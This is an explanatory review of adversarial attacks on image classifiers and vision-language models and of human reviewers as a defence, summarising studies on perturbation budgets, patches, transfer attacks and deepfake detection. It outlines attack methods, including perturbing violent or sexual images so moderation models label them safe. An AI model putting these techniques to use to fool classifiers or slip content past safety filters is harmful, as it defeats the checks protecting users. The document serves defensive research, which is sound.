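# Human-machine teaming as a defence against adversarial attacks on computer vision

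## Adversarial images, manipulated media and the case for adding a person

Computer vision systems are programs that sort images into categories, find objects in them or describe them in words. Car makers, border agencies, hospitals and social media companies use them. Almost all current systems are neural networks, which learn their task from large sets of example images. These networks have a well-documented vulnerability to altered images. For example, someone can alter a picture of a banana so that a network classifies it as a toaster, while a person still sees a banana. An input deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong is called an adversarial example.

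One proposed defence pairs the vision system with a human reviewer, who checks its answers and can correct or overrule them. Few experiments have measured how well a person and a vision model perform together on attacked images. Most of the evidence comes from related research, chiefly on how people spot deepfakes and how they use advice from AI systems in general.

### How attackers make an adversarial example

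A digital image is a long list of numbers. In an ordinary colour photograph each pixel has three of them, for red, green and blue, and each is a level between 0 and 255. Researchers usually divide by 255, so that the values run from 0 to 1. Write x for the original image and x′ for the altered one. The attacker looks for an x′ that the model gets wrong, within a limit:

max over i of |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε

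Here i runs over every value in the image, and ε (epsilon) is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make to any single value. This rule does not limit how many pixels change, as Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt (2020) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification*. Researchers use it and similar measures of distance as stand-ins for visibility, because what the human eye can see is hard to express as a formula.

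At ε = 8/255, a common setting, an attacker can raise or lower each colour value in a pixel by up to eight levels. If a pixel has red at 120, green at 64 and blue at 250, red can range from 112 to 128, green from 56 to 72, and blue from 242 to 255, the top of the scale. If more red, less green and more blue each push the model towards a mistake, the attacker sets the pixel to 128, 56 and 255, then repeats the calculation for every other pixel.

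The directions come from the model itself. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the simplest recipe, the fast gradient sign method. Training a network means adjusting its parameters θ to lower a cost J, which is high when the network's answer is far from the correct label y. The attacker leaves the parameters alone and changes the image so as to raise the cost:

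x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓ J gives the slope of the loss J with respect to each value in the image. The attack uses only the sign of each slope, moving each value up or down by the full budget. Later attacks, such as projected gradient descent, take many smaller steps and trim the total change to fit the budget after each one.

According to Goodfellow and colleagues, such small changes matter because they add up. Suppose a model computes its score by multiplying each of n values by a weight and summing the results, and the weights have average size m. An attack that changes each value by ε then shifts the score by ε·m·n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so at 8/255 the shift is about 4,700 times m. This is equivalent to switching about 4,700 average values from black to full brightness, or the reverse, whichever helps the attacker. Random noise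 of the same size, such as the grain in a photograph, does far less harm because it mostly cancels out. Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, and Machado and colleagues list several rival explanations, none of which has won general acceptance.

This method assumes that the attacker can compute the model's gradients. That is usually impossible for a commercial system, so attackers build the image against openly available models and rely on what researchers call transfer, where the same image also misleads the closed model.

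### Patches and altered objects

An attacker can also use a change that people can easily see. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, dropped the limit on how much a pixel may change and confined the changes to a small region. They optimised one pattern over many photographs, positions, sizes and rotations, so that a printed sticker would work in scenes they had never seen. The VGG16 classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. When the sticker was placed beside the banana, it labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. A picture of a real toaster, pasted in as a control, worked far less well. The patch had some effect on a phone app that the team had not designed it for, but only when it filled a large part of the picture.

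Other attacks change the object itself. Brown and colleagues mention spectacle frames that make face recognition software mistake the wearer for someone else, and a 3D-printed turtle that a network classifies as a rifle. Traffic signs are the standard example. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) describes laboratory and road tests in which black and white stickers on a sign caused the misreading the attacker had chosen, then looks for plain stickers that work at the same spot on many signs. Such an attack has to work despite changes in distance, angle and light, which pushes the attacker towards marks that a passer-by can see.

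### Whether current models are still vulnerable

Adversarial images can fool even the large commercial models that answer questions about images. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered 1,000 photographs so that a model would describe a different picture of their choosing. They built the alterations using three open models, without querying the commercial ones. At ε = 16/255, the attack succeeded on average 77.1% of the time across ten commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. An automatic judge decided whether each attack had succeeded by comparing the model's caption for the altered image with its caption for the target picture.

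On six of those models, the average success rate rose with the perturbation budget, from 47.7% at 8/255 to 67.3% at 12/255 and 81.4% at 16/255. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) notes that a larger ε fools the model more often but also makes the change easier for a person to detect. The attacks that succeed most often are therefore also the easiest for a reviewer to see, although the changes may still be faint. More reasoning by the model did not reliably help. On GPT-5.5, the attack's success rate rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% with high reasoning effort.

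Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, report attack success rates of up to 97% on GPT-5, Gemini-3.5-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and up to 93% without querying the model under attack. They kept a standard measure of image fidelity above 30 decibels, which means pixel values typically changed by less than about eight levels out of 255. Some models resist attack much better than others. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), a model called a military tank an ambulance, but targeted attacks succeeded only about 2% of the time on one small open model, Phi-3.5-Vision, compared with more than 45% on another, Granite-Vision, at larger attack budgets.

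The best-studied defence is adversarial training, which mixes attacked images into the training set. Researchers judge it by accuracy under attack, the share of attacked inputs that the model classifies correctly. Overall accuracy can hide failures on these inputs, since a model that gets 990 clean images right and ten attacked ones wrong is 99% accurate overall but has zero accuracy under attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed 186 adversarially trained classifiers. The most robust one on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, scored 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% under attack at a perturbation budget of 8/255. On ImageNet, which has ordinary photographs in a thousand categories, thirty such models averaged 73.12% on clean images and 46.69% under attack at a budget of 4/255. Their clean accuracy was on average 8.5 points lower than that of the same architectures trained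 normally.

Any such figure covers only the attacks that the testers tried. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces, and many defences have failed against one. Machado and colleagues list some sixty defences and, for more than twenty, cite later work that bypassed them. A fair test of human review must likewise include an attacker who knows that a person is watching and shapes the image accordingly. The test need not demand perfection, though. In *Robustness of Machine Learning Systems*, Brink, van Stijn and colleagues regard perfect defences as impossible and aim instead to make attacks require enough resources to deter the attacker. Their overview sorts defences by stage, from data collection to later updates of the model, and does not include human review as a category.

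### Manipulated media

Manipulated media are images or video altered or generated to mislead viewers. Deepfakes, in which a program swaps a face or makes a person appear to say something they never said, are a familiar example. A forger may need to fool only viewers, as with a fabricated clip of a politician on social media. If the forger must also get past a detector, a program that flags attacked or manipulated inputs, they can add a small perturbation to a convincing fake so that the detector classifies it as genuine.

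An ordinary adversarial image, unlike the fabricated clip, is made to fool a model rather than a person. In a moderation test, Nie and colleagues perturbed violent, sexual and otherwise unsafe images so that a model would call them safe. The share that GPT-5.5 caught fell from 76.3% to 9.1%, and for Claude Opus 4.8 it fell from 65.7% to 1.0%. In some cases the model described a violent scene as people walking near a wall. A human moderator who opened the same file would presumably see the violence at once.

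### Recognising the content and noticing the tampering

A reviewer can therefore do two different jobs, recognising what the image shows and noticing that someone has tampered with it. People can do the first well and fail at the second. With small perturbations, the expected result is that the reviewer recognises the tank in the photograph but doesn't notice that the file has been altered.

If a reviewer identifies an adversarial image correctly without noticing the tampering, that may be enough for a single decision. But nobody learns that an attack is under way, and whatever the attacker sends next goes to the same model. This is a serious loss if the reviewer sees only a fraction of the images. With manipulated media, recognising the content does not help, because the fake is a recognisable picture of something that did not happen, and the defence depends entirely on noticing the tampering.

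Patches pose a further difficulty, because a reviewer has to both see the mark and know that it could be an attack. Brown and colleagues remark that people may notice a patch but take it for a piece of art. Similarly, a sticker on a stop sign looks like vandalism to most drivers. McCoppin, Kennedy and colleagues (2023) state in *Overcoming Adversarial Attacks for Human-in-the-Loop Applications* that adversarial images do not fool people in the way they fool networks, but that users are generally unable to detect them.

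### The argument for a team

The case for adding a person is that people and models make different mistakes. If the person and the model fail on different images, at least one of them is right about most images, and a good procedure for combining their answers could be more accurate than either alone.

For a reviewer of given accuracy, the benefit of adding them depends on how much their errors overlap with the model's. Suppose a model gets 53% of attacked images wrong, roughly the ImageNet average above, and a reviewer gets 10% of the same images wrong (an invented figure). If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on about 5% of the images. If the model is also wrong on every image the reviewer gets wrong, both are wrong on 10%, and even an arbiter who always chose correctly between their answers could do no better than the reviewer alone.

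In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether people's errors differ from those of adversarially trained classifiers, which might be expected to see most like people. They generated 1,008 images, each built so that two classifiers would confidently give different labels, and asked 60 people to choose between the two. Each of the four classifiers matched individual people's choices 48.6 to 51.3% of the time on the images built to make it disagree with another classifier. The majority choice of the other participants matched them 85.0 to 86.8% of the time.

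The first of these results is unsurprising, because when two models always give opposite answers to a two-way question, exactly one of them agrees with any given person, so their average agreement has to be 50%. A more informative comparison uses 17 other robust models that were not used to make the images. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. This gap supports the premise that people and models make different mistakes, although the images were odd-looking, synthetic and had no official right answer. The study did not test teaming, since no participant worked with a model.

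The team needs more than a reviewer whose errors differ from the model's. The reviewer must be right on the images the model gets wrong, and psychologists have found that some perturbations slightly sway human judgements too. Those images must also reach the reviewer, which is a problem if automatic detectors select them, because attackers have repeatedly evaded such detectors. The reviewer must then keep to a correct answer when the model confidently gives a different one. These conditions must still hold once the attacker knows how the team works.

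### Where a person can enter

The most obvious place to add a person is at the point of judgement, where they look at an image and decide, either alone or after seeing the model's answer. People also shape the outcome at other points.

During training, people collect and label the images from which the model learns. Attackers can also slip corrupted examples into this training set, which researchers call poisoning. McCoppin and colleagues built a prototype tool that lets users sort images into "poisoned" and "benign", and a detection model learns from their choices as they go.

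There has to be a way to choose which cases a person sees. The model can follow a deferral rule, passing some cases to a person instead of deciding them automatically, or an analyst can pick out files that look odd. A person can also audit a sample of images the system has already processed. An audit comes too late for those images, but it can reveal an attack that nobody noticed at the time, and it gives an estimate of how often the team is wrong.

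### Measuring a reviewer

Percentages of correct answers are a poor guide to how well someone spots tampering, because they mix up eyesight and caution. Psychologists separate the two with signal detection theory. Show a reviewer 100 tampered and 100 untouched images. The hit rate is the share of tampered images that the reviewer calls tampered, and the false-alarm rate is the share of untouched images that the reviewer calls tampered. From these come two numbers:

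d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ · [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Discrimination, d′ (said "d-prime"), measures how well the reviewer tells tampered images from untouched ones. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer answers "tampered" equally often for both. Response bias, c, measures the reviewer's general leaning towards one answer, which here is "untouched" when c is positive.

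| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Correct out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 84% | 16% | 1.99 | 0.00 | 168 |
| Reviewer B | 50% | 2% | 2.05 | 1.03 | 148 |

Reviewer B discriminates between tampered and clean images about as well as the other reviewer, but misses half of the tampered ones because B wants more evidence before raising an alarm. Telling B that a false alarm does little harm might therefore help more than training B to look harder. Accuracy under attack, which in this task is the same as the hit rate, makes B look much weaker because it does not separate the ability to discriminate from the willingness to raise an alarm. It would also give a perfect score to a reviewer who called every image tampered, so it should be reported with accuracy on clean images.

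The same calculations apply to a reviewer who sees a model's answer and may overrule it. Rejecting a wrong answer counts as a hit, and rejecting a right one counts as a false alarm. Response bias is the reviewer's tendency to accept or reject the model's advice.

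## What people notice in adversarial images

The size of a perturbation largely determines whether people notice it. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025) is mainly about a way of training more robust networks, but it also reports an online survey to find out how large a perturbation can be before people notice it. The survey is a rare direct measurement of how often people spot perturbations at different budgets.

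Each of the 330 participants judged 50 pictures of birds as "perturbed" or "not perturbed". The pictures were ten photographs, each shown in one untouched version and four attacked versions, with perturbation budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Participants almost always missed the smallest changes, but they detected more than half of the attacked images at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255.

Calculating d′ from these hit rates requires the false-alarm rate on the untouched bird photographs, which Redgrave and Czajka plot on a chart but don't state in their text. It was probably low, because participants rarely called images altered by 1/255 perturbed, and an untouched photograph should look no more suspicious than those. Catching 80% of the images at 8/255 gives a d′ of about 2.1 if the false-alarm rate was 10%, or about 1.4 if it was 30%.

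The survey made the task easier than it would be at work. Before starting, participants saw an untouched picture next to one attacked at 8/255, then another pair with the attack at 1/255, so they knew what kind of change to look for. They saw every bird five times, once without any perturbation. Four in five pictures were attacked, whereas a working reviewer might see very few attacks, which would make each one easier to miss.

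People who are not looking for perturbations seem to let much larger ones pass. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2020) describes a test in which 130 people judged single images as either "natural and realistic" or "not natural or realistic". They called images with a perturbation of 16/255 natural 77.3% of the time, although participants in the bird survey caught more than four in five at half that size. The two studies used different pictures, and someone can notice graininess and still find a photograph realistic. Even so, the gap is wide enough to suggest that participants in the bird survey caught so many largely because of the instructions and examples they were given.

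Researchers who design attacks often call them imperceptible without checking. In *Hide and Seek*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) implemented 20 published attacks and collected more than 30,000 judgements from over 1,500 questionnaire responses. Some questions asked people to compare an attacked image with its original, and others asked them to pick out attacked images without seeing the original. Most of the attacks were visible. The researchers also computed 24 automatic measures of image similarity and quality, but these often disagreed with what people saw, so an attacker can't rely on them to predict whether a reviewer will notice an attacked image.

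### How much change an attacker needs

An ordinary network fails on changes much smaller than those people can see. In Redgrave and Czajka's tests, a standard bird classifier's accuracy fell from 73.7% on untouched photographs to 0.15% at a perturbation budget of 1/255. An attacker who can compute that network's gradients therefore has no reason to make a noticeable change.

Adversarial training makes a classifier harder to fool but lowers its accuracy on untouched photographs. Of the adversarially trained versions of that classifier, the one most accurate under attack at 8/255 labelled only 53% of untouched photographs correctly, but still labelled 44% of images correctly at 1/255. Reducing its accuracy to 5.6% took a perturbation of 8/255, which most of the survey's participants could see. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) likewise reports that visible artefacts appear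 once an attack has to work reliably against robust networks.

Attackers who cannot compute the model's gradients also need larger perturbation budgets. The transfer attack by Nie and colleagues worked much more often at 16/255 than at 8/255. A person looking for perturbations has a good chance of seeing one at either budget.

Human review and adversarial training could therefore complement each other, with the hardened model resisting some of the faint perturbations and the reviewer catching the stronger ones. Redgrave and Czajka reason similarly when they call small perturbations the greater danger in systems with human operators. But nobody in their survey worked with a model, so the benefit of combining the two defences is still inferred from separate measurements.

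### Recognising the object anyway

A reviewer who misses the tampering may still name the object correctly. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) describes an early test in which 349 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, looked at handwritten digits. Some of the digits carried an attack that could change up to about 14% of the pixels, but people still read the great majority of them correctly. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result for photographs. People made relatively few errors classifying single attacked images, even when the attack could shift each pixel value by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255.

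People do worse at checking a label they are shown than at naming an object themselves. *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017) reports a study in which crowd workers saw attacked photographs together with the network's label. A label counted as accepted if at least four of five workers agreed with it, and they accepted 22.01% of the labels that the attack had produced.

The workers were not necessarily wrong. Many photographs contain several objects, but the ImageNet collection gives each photograph only one official label. An attack can succeed by making the network label a picture by another object in it instead of the main one. For example, a photograph labelled "keyboard" might show a desk with a keyboard and a mug. If an attack changes the network's answer to "mug", a person who agrees that the photograph shows a mug is correct but hasn't caught the attack.

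Reviewers asked "What is the main object here?" should therefore catch some attacks that they would miss if asked "Is this label right?" An attacker who needs a particular wrong label, such as "ambulance" for a tank, can't use this trick unless the scene contains an ambulance.

### Guessing the model's wrong answer

A reviewer who could predict how a model will go wrong would know which images to distrust. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) tested whether people can make such predictions. They told participants about a machine that sometimes gives surprising answers about pictures, then showed them pictures that had led to such answers and asked them to guess what the machine had answered.

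In the basic version, a participant saw one image and two labels. One label was the network's answer, and the other came from another image chosen at random from the set. Psychologists call this a forced choice because participants have to pick one label even if neither seems right, so guessing scores 50%.

Zhou and Firestone ran eight experiments on five sets of images. Three sets contained ordinary things that an attacker had altered: handwritten digits, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer-rendered objects with a misleading surface texture. The other two contained "fooling images", patterns that mean little to people but a network confidently labels as an object. One set had coloured shapes and stripes, and the other looked like television static.

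In every experiment, more than 80% of participants matched the network more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers objected in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) that this figure exaggerates the agreement. They used the same data to calculate the average share of images on which participants chose the network's label.

| Images | Options | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
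|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes and stripes | Network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Shapes and stripes | Network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Shapes and stripes, guessing the machine's answer | 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Shapes and stripes, answering "What is this?" | 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Television static | Eight images for one label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
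| Altered digits | Nine digits, without the true one | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noise patch | Network's label or a random one | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Textured 3D objects | Network's label or a random one | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The two experiments with 48 labels show the problem most clearly. Someone who matched the network on two images out of 48 counted as above chance, and so did half of those who matched it on one. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that about 45% of participants guessing at random would have counted as above chance. None of the 335 people in those experiments agreed with the network on half or more of the images.

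The choice of alternative labels also affects the score. Dujmović and colleagues took ten of the patterns and replaced the random alternatives with labels that shared an obvious feature of the image. For example, a network had labelled an image containing a fluorescent orange curve "volcano", so they offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as alternatives. With alternatives selected this way, participants chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, compared with 49.8% with random alternatives and 25% expected by chance. With the random alternatives, participants had apparently been ruling out labels that did not fit the colours and shapes, without recognising the object the network had named.

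Zhou and Firestone had proposed a more general rule, the "knowable noise" conjecture: if an attack's noise is visible, works across models and fools a system as good as a person at recognising things, people will tend to find that it resembles the wrong label. Dujmović and colleagues tested this with 20 patterns that fooled at least nine out of ten networks in the same way. People agreed with the networks more often than chance when the alternative labels were random, but slightly less often than chance when the alternatives were competing labels. The team also generated new static-like images, and people could not match any of these to its label above chance. The conjecture looks doubtful for abstract patterns, but it has not been tested as rigorously on altered photographs, which matter more to most reviewers.

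Human insight works best on the noise patches. Zhou and Firestone found above-chance agreement on all 22 photographs, and the attack's designers had already remarked that the noise sometimes looks like a small version of the target. When a model labels a subway train a milk can, a reviewer who knows the label may be able to find something like a milk can in the corner.

These experiments do not show that people detect attacks unprompted. Every picture was adversarial, the participants knew that the machine's answers were surprising, and the machine's answer was always among the options. In the digits experiment, the options excluded the digit they actually saw. Zhou and Firestone thought it unlikely that people had spontaneously recognised most of the images. In a well-known example, a faint perturbation across a whole photograph of a panda made a network answer "gibbon", and they doubted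 that anyone could find the gibbon in it.

The ability could still help a reviewer who is already suspicious. Zhou and Firestone give the example of odd marks on a speed limit sign, where there are only a few numbers an attacker could want the model to read.

### Recognisable shapes inside the noise

Faint perturbations can also contain shapes that people recognise, although nobody can see them in a single attack. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) suspected that noise obscured these shapes and that each network's perturbation held only fragments of them. To test this, they averaged 2,700 perturbations for each of 200 photographs, using 270 networks and ten slightly different noisy copies of the photograph for each network.

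The averaged perturbation of a shark photograph showed the outline of a shark. Menn and colleagues split the 200 averaged perturbations into four groups and showed each group to twelve people, who identified the class from a list of 20. Excluding the highest and lowest scores in each group, participants averaged 80.7% correct, compared with 5% for guessing.

The correct answer in this test was the object in the original photograph rather than the network's incorrect label. The attacks were untargeted, meaning they were designed to produce any wrong answer. Such attacks work partly by cancelling the features that identify the object, and the perturbation resembles a photographic negative of the object. Targeted attacks instead add features of the target class, at least where the two classes are alike. A hen perturbed towards "cock" gained a larger, redder crest, and a Siamese cat perturbed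 towards "tiger" gained orange fur and clearer stripes.

The participants saw the perturbation by itself, with its contrast adjusted to make it easier to see. A reviewer would see it less clearly because it would be faint and on top of a photograph.

The averaged perturbations, which contain recognisable shapes, transferred between models better than perturbations from a single network. At a budget of about 5/255, single-network perturbations lowered the average accuracy of four test networks from 81.8% to 63.3%, while the averaged ones lowered it to 13.2%. If the perturbations that fool many models also have the most structure that people can recognise, an attacker targeting a closed model will find it harder to hide the attack from a human reviewer. The same structure might also influence the reviewer's judgement.

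### Perturbations that sway people

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tried to build perturbations that would mislead people as well as models. They optimised each perturbation against ten networks at once. They also added a layer to the front of each network to blur the image roughly as the eye does, more strongly away from the centre, so that the attack could not depend on details nobody would see. The perturbations could change each pixel value by up to 32/255, which is enough to notice.

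The 38 participants saw each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds. They then saw a rapid series of random black-and-white patterns and pressed a button to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

Any noise makes a briefly shown image harder to recognise, so the experiment needed a control. Elsayed and colleagues turned the perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph. This keeps the amount and texture of the noise but destroys its alignment with the picture, and the flipped perturbation changed the test networks' answers on fewer than 1.5% of images. Most participants did worse with the perturbation the right way up: 22 of 35 for cats and dogs, 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 for broccoli and cabbage.

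In a further test, both available answers were wrong. For example, participants might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to answer "cat" or "dog". In all three groups of images, they chose the attacker's target class more often than chance, so the perturbation steered their choices to some extent as well as confusing them.

The effect was modest. Veerabadran and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the earlier one, appear to report the same experiment, since the participant numbers match exactly. They report that errors rose by 4 to 9 percentage points over the upside-down control. They also repeated the test on cats and dogs with 50 people and no time limit. Participants still got 13.5% of the attacked images wrong, compared with 8.9% of the controls. Veerabadran and colleagues caution that a perturbation this large may simply cover parts of the animal that people need to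 see.

Their main experiments avoided this problem by using much smaller perturbations, from 2/255 to 16/255. Participants saw two copies of one photograph side by side, each perturbed differently, for as long as they liked. They then had to choose which copy looked more like a given class. In one experiment, the photograph showed nothing from that class. For example, a participant might see two nearly identical omelettes, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards something else, and have to choose the more cat-like one.

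People's choices were biased in the same direction as the networks'. In each of three experiments with nearly 400 participants, they picked the expected image more often than the 50% that guessing would give, by 3 to 5 percentage points in one experiment and 5 to 7 in the other two. Even perturbations limited to 2/255 had a measurable effect. In the omelette experiment, people made the expected choice 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a network that had not been used to make the images.

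A figure of 52% means two more choices in every hundred than chance would produce, on a question with no correct answer. It doesn't mean that anyone mistook an omelette for a cat. The result matters for theories of vision because it suggests that people and networks are sensitive to some of the same fine patterns in images. A bias of this size should rarely change the answer of a reviewer who has a clear picture and enough time.

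An adversarial perturbation could matter more when the image is ambiguous or the reviewer only glances at it. Elsayed and colleagues show an image of a spider that participants frequently mistook for a snake when they saw it briefly. In such cases the person errs in the same direction as the model.

An attacker might also improve on these results. When participants compared images made with two kinds of network, they found the attack more convincing when it used a self-attention model, a newer design that directly relates distant parts of an image. This model's perturbations followed the edges of objects more closely. So far, though, the images that sway people most also have the most visible noise.

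### Patches that people see and patches they accept

Conventional adversarial patches are easy to spot. *Generating Adversarial yet Inconspicuous Patches with a Single Image* (2020) reports a test with 102 answer sheets. People found the patch by Brown and colleagues, the design behind the toaster sticker, in 93.63% of the images that contained it, and wrongly reported a patch in 12.15% of the natural images. These two rates give a d′ of about 2.7.

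People noticed the paper's own patch, which a program generates to blend in with its surroundings, far less often. They reported it in only 36.96% of the images that contained it. The d′ was about 0.8, which means they could still tell patched from natural images to some extent.

A later patch design is even harder to see. *IAP* (2025) describes a test with 28 people who all had a background in machine learning, 82% of whom already knew about adversarial examples. They saw each attacked image next to its clean original and said whether the left, the right, both or neither was adversarial. They picked out a conventional patch 94.5% of the time and the new one 4.2%. With the new patch, they mostly thought both images were clean. A reviewer at work would not have the original for comparison and would be unlikely to do better.

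People notice adversarial patches mainly because of their contrast and strangeness. *Inconspicuous Adversarial Patches for Fooling Image Recognition Systems on Mobile Devices* (2021) concludes from a user study that strong contrast with the background draws attention, and that meaningless patterns alert people that something is wrong. Attackers can reduce both, although they have less freedom with a printed patch than with a digital one.

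Other attacks leave the change visible but make it look innocent. In the *Adversarial Camouflage* study, people called images with a conventional patch natural 19.0% of the time, compared with 80.7% for attacks disguised in a natural style. The latter figure was slightly higher than for the small perturbations in the same test. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) describes attacks on traffic signs that imitate ordinary damage, and 32 people rated them nearly as realistic as real signs. *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023) uses patches that look like ordinary pictures, printed on T-shirts to mislead object detectors. Some of the 114 people in its user study ranked the patches as more natural than real images.

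Attackers can change the colours or textures of a whole photograph. For *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019), 598 online workers saw an original and an attacked version together for three seconds and picked the realistic one. They chose the attacked version 47.6% of the time when the attack had changed the colours and 43.3% when it had changed the textures. Workers who could not tell the two apart would choose it 50% of the time. These attacks change pixel values by large amounts, so a limit on pixel changes, such as 8/255, does not measure how visible they are.

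The people who ran most of these tests had designed the attacks and wanted to show that they were hard to notice. Several tests also used small groups. The results are best read as showing what a careful attacker can achieve.

Looking more carefully might help people find a faint patch, but it won't help with a worn sign or a printed T-shirt, which they already see clearly and find natural.

The model's output can expose the T-shirt. If a system that counts people finds none in a street, a reviewer who sees a man in a patterned shirt there knows that something has gone wrong, whether or not the shirt looks suspicious. For attacks of this kind, recognising the scene is a better defence than searching for tampering, provided that the reviewer looks at the image.

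### Practice and training

There is little evidence on whether training would make people better at noticing attacks. Zhou and Firestone saw a practice effect with the television-static images, as accuracy rose over the eight trials. They suggest that familiarity could help people detect and decipher such images.

Part of that gain may have come from elimination. All eight images stayed on the screen throughout, so a participant who had already used some of them had fewer left to choose from. Participants were also matching images to labels, which is quite different from noticing an attack among ordinary photographs.

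Expertise alone does not seem to be enough. The participants in the *IAP* test knew the field and still missed nearly all of the faint patches. Redgrave and Czajka's participants, who had no special background, did well at 8/255 after seeing two pairs of examples. But everyone in that survey saw the examples, so there is no untrained group to show how much the examples helped.

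## How well people detect manipulated media

People can learn quickly to spot manipulated photographs, at least under favourable conditions. *Human detection of machine manipulated media* (Groh, Epstein and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment on Deep Angel, a website that used a neural network to erase an object from a photograph, such as a boat at sea, and fill the gap with plausible background. Visitors saw two photographs of different scenes side by side, one untouched and one from a set of 440 altered pictures, and picked the one with something missing. The site revealed the answer after every guess and then offered another pair.

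Between August 2018 and May 2019, the site collected 242,216 guesses from 16,542 IP addresses, each of which Groh and colleagues treated as one person. Visitors chose correctly 86% of the time. Among people who saw at least ten pairs, accuracy rose from 78% on the first pair to 88% on the tenth, then levelled off. Ten pairs took them 74 seconds on average. The site picked the pairs at random, so the later ones were no easier, and the improvement remained when Groh and colleagues left out pictures that a visitor had already seen. Accuracy also rose, from 75% to 83%, on pictures whose editing an outside rater judged to be of high quality.

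Every visitor got feedback, so the experiment can't separate the effect of feedback from that of practice. The altered pictures came from visitors' uploads, while the untouched ones came from a research collection, so some people may have learned to recognise the collection as well as the editing.

### Why a pair is easier than a single image

A reviewer usually has one image, which may not have been altered. Deep Angel visitors saw two, knew that exactly one was altered, and only had to pick the more suspicious one. They did not have to decide how much evidence justifies an alarm, so a general tendency to judge images untouched could not lower their scores. The second picture also helped, because a slightly odd photograph stands out more beside one that looks normal.

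Signal detection theory puts a number on the difference. For a judge with a given d′, the expected scores are:

correct choices from pairs = Φ(d′/√2)

correct answers on single images = Φ(d′/2)

The function Φ reverses z, turning a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. The second formula assumes the judge favours neither answer. A score of 88% on pairs implies a d′ of about 1.66, and the same judge would get about 80% of single images right. If that judge favoured "untouched" as strongly as Reviewer B in the earlier example (c of about 1), they would catch only 43% of the altered images.

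Feedback also makes the task easier, because visitors learn from each answer what this network's erasures look like. A working reviewer, however, may never find out which of their decisions were wrong.

Showing people a real and a fake image side by side doesn't help if they cannot see any difference. *Testing Human Ability To Detect "Deepfake" Images of Human Faces* (Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg, 2022) describes an experiment by Shen and colleagues in which 176 people tried to pick the generated face from such pairs. Accuracy was 49.1%, and 49.7% when the backgrounds were blacked out to focus attention on the faces.

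### Pooled results from earlier studies

*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) combined results from 56 papers with 86,155 participants. The participants' average accuracy across all media was 55.54%.

| Medium | Results pooled | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 8 | 62.08% | 38.23–83.18% |
| Images | 18 | 53.16% | 42.12–64.64% |
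| Text | 15 | 52.00% | 37.42–65.88% |
| Video | 26 | 57.31% | 47.80–66.57% |
| All media | 67 | 55.54% | 48.87–62.10% |

Every interval includes 50%, so Diel and colleagues conclude that detection was not significantly better than chance. This does not show that people were guessing. The audio interval includes both very poor and fairly good detection, and the intervals overlap too much to rank the media.

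A newer analysis found almost the same average accuracy but reached the opposite conclusion. Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, pooled 51 experiments on still pictures of faces, with 13,197 participants, and found that accuracy was above chance, at 56.1%. The disagreement hardly matters for a reviewer, since someone who is right 56% of the time is of little use alone. Results also differed widely between studies, so the average is a poor guide to how well people detect any particular kind of fake.

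### Students against detectors on faces and videos

In *Is this real?*, Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested people and detectors on the same material. In their first study, 2,203 undergraduates each rated 200 faces, half of them fake, on a scale from 1 (fake) to 10 (real). The fakes came from StyleGAN2, a program that generates portraits of people who do not exist, and the researchers had removed pictures with visible flaws.

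The students did no better than chance. They classified 67% of the real faces as real, but also 69% of the fakes, so their overall accuracy was 49%. A neural network detector correctly classified 97% of the real faces and 97% of the fakes. A second detector, which checks for telltale frequency patterns in the image, was 79% accurate overall.

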